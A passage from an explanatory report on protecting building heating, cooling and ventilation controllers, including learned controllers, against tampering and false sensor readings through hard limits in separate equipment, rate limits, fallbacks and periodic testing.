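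In a freezer, for example, a timer separate from the controller could end every defrost after 40 minutes and block the next one for several hours. A command to defrost for eight hours would then cause only 40 minutes of warming. A thermal cut-out, a switch that opens the heater's circuit above a fixed temperature, would add protection against fire. It has no network address, so nobody can change its setting remotely.

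If the limits are on the same settings page as the set point, an intruder who opens the page can change both. Only a limit in separate equipment will stop someone who controls the settings. The US agencies' advice to review set-point ranges is still worth following, because the review takes a few minutes and the ranges stop a careless technician or attacker.

Exit doors have long had protection of this kind. Fire codes generally require that people can leave a building during a fire, whatever the access control software commands. In a common design, a magnet that needs power holds the door shut, and the fire alarm cuts the power directly. Other doors have a mechanical handle on the inside, so the electronic lock only controls entry. The handle is the better choice for the server room, because a released magnet leaves the door unlocked from both sides.

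Limits can also cover speed. In Ali and colleagues' hotel controller, the command to a cooling valve can move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes:

new opening = last opening + requested change, cut to between −10 and +10

With a rate limit of 2 percentage points per minute, a valve that is 40% open takes 20 minutes to close. The limit does not prevent the closure, because the permitted range still runs from 0% to 100%, but it gives an alarm time to reach someone. None of these protective layers learns from data, so false data cannot change how they work.

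The controller also returns to advisory mode if its measured violation rate reaches 60%, which seems lenient. So far it has issued commands for 104 units only in shadow mode, in which the software logs the commands but the equipment does not carry them out, so the envelope has not yet had to protect a real room.

Some researchers try to prove that the learned controller itself is safe. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) combines learned heating and cooling control with a safety check after training. In a simulated home with eight zones, one of its controllers broke the comfort limits 67% less than written rules did, and another used 27.6% less energy. Such a check applies only to the version of the model that was checked, so it must be repeated after every retraining, while an external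 limit stays valid.

Restricting an AI system to a safe operating range reduces its performance somewhat. Gamble and Gao write that they deliberately kept Google's cooling software to a narrower range than it could have used, giving up some energy savings for reliability. The software still cut energy use by around 30% on average.

### What can go wrong inside the limits

Limiting an office's set points to between 18 °C and 24 °C still allows it to be kept at 18 °C all winter. An intruder could also waste energy or wear out pumps using only commands within the allowed range. If this happened in several thousand buildings on a hot afternoon, it would cause a problem for the grid even though each building's limits were working as designed. Tian and colleagues leave the effect of coordinated attacks on the grid for future work.

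Limiting the set point does not protect against a false reading. If the thermostat reads 6 °C too low and the set point is 21 °C, the controller heats the room to 27 °C, even though the set point stays within its permitted range. The owner also needs a physical limit, such as a cap on the temperature of the water going to the heating coil, or a separate thermostat that shuts the valve above 25 °C.

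Stricter limits reduce the harm from false readings but increase waste. In the meeting room with ten people, a false count of zero would eventually let the carbon dioxide rise 1.8 times as far above the outdoor level as it should. If the owner sets a minimum of 85 cubic feet of fresh air per minute during office hours, enough for five people, the factor falls to 1.3, but the system supplies 25 cubic feet per minute more than needed whenever the room is empty.

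A fallback takes over when the controller breaks its limits or the readings make no sense. Google's software automatically and gradually switches to a neutral state, so that the equipment's operation doesn't change abruptly. Ali and colleagues keep rule-based set points and valve positions as a fallback.

A fallback that reads the same false thermometer as the controller will be wrong in the same way. For a few hours, the safest fallback may be one that reads no sensors, such as holding the valve at its usual opening for that time of day. Urbina and colleagues describe similar earlier work in which a system that detected a false sensor ran on its model's estimates alone. The researchers made sure that a false alarm could never push the plant into a dangerous state, which matters because most alarms will be false.

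### Which of these an ordinary building can run

These ratings use the same four tests as the ones for networks and devices, and they are just as rough.

| Measure | Cost per building | Expert tuning on site | Works on old equipment | Survives a change of contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thermometer and alarm | Low | Little | Yes | Yes, if the alarm goes to the owner |
| Residual checks | Moderate | Much | Yes, if something logs the readings | Rarely, because the model needs refitting |
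| Resilient control | High | Much | Rarely | Unlikely |
| Adversarial training | Low, if the vendor does it once for all customers | Little | Only with a learned controller | Yes, while the vendor supports it |
| Hard limits in separate equipment | Low to moderate | Some, once | Mostly | Yes, if someone records why they are there |
| Rule-based fallback | Low, where the old rules still exist | Some | Yes | Only if someone tests it |

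Residual checks look best suited to a chain with identical shops, because one model can be the starting point for every shop and one team can handle the alarms. For a single office block, adding checks beyond the air handler's existing rules is probably not worth the trouble.

Resilient control needs a detailed model of the building and a controller that plans ahead, and few buildings have either. The 2023 version took about six seconds per decision on a desktop computer, so computing power is a smaller obstacle than the expertise needed to build and maintain the model.

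The thermometer and the hard limits suit almost any building, including one with a 20-year-old boiler and no security staff. But both can fail without anyone noticing, for example if the thermometer's battery runs flat, or if a technician wires around a cut-out that keeps tripping and forgets to remove the wire. Someone should test both once a year, by warming the thermometer in their hand to see whether the phone rings, and by setting the controller to a temperature that the equipment should not allow.
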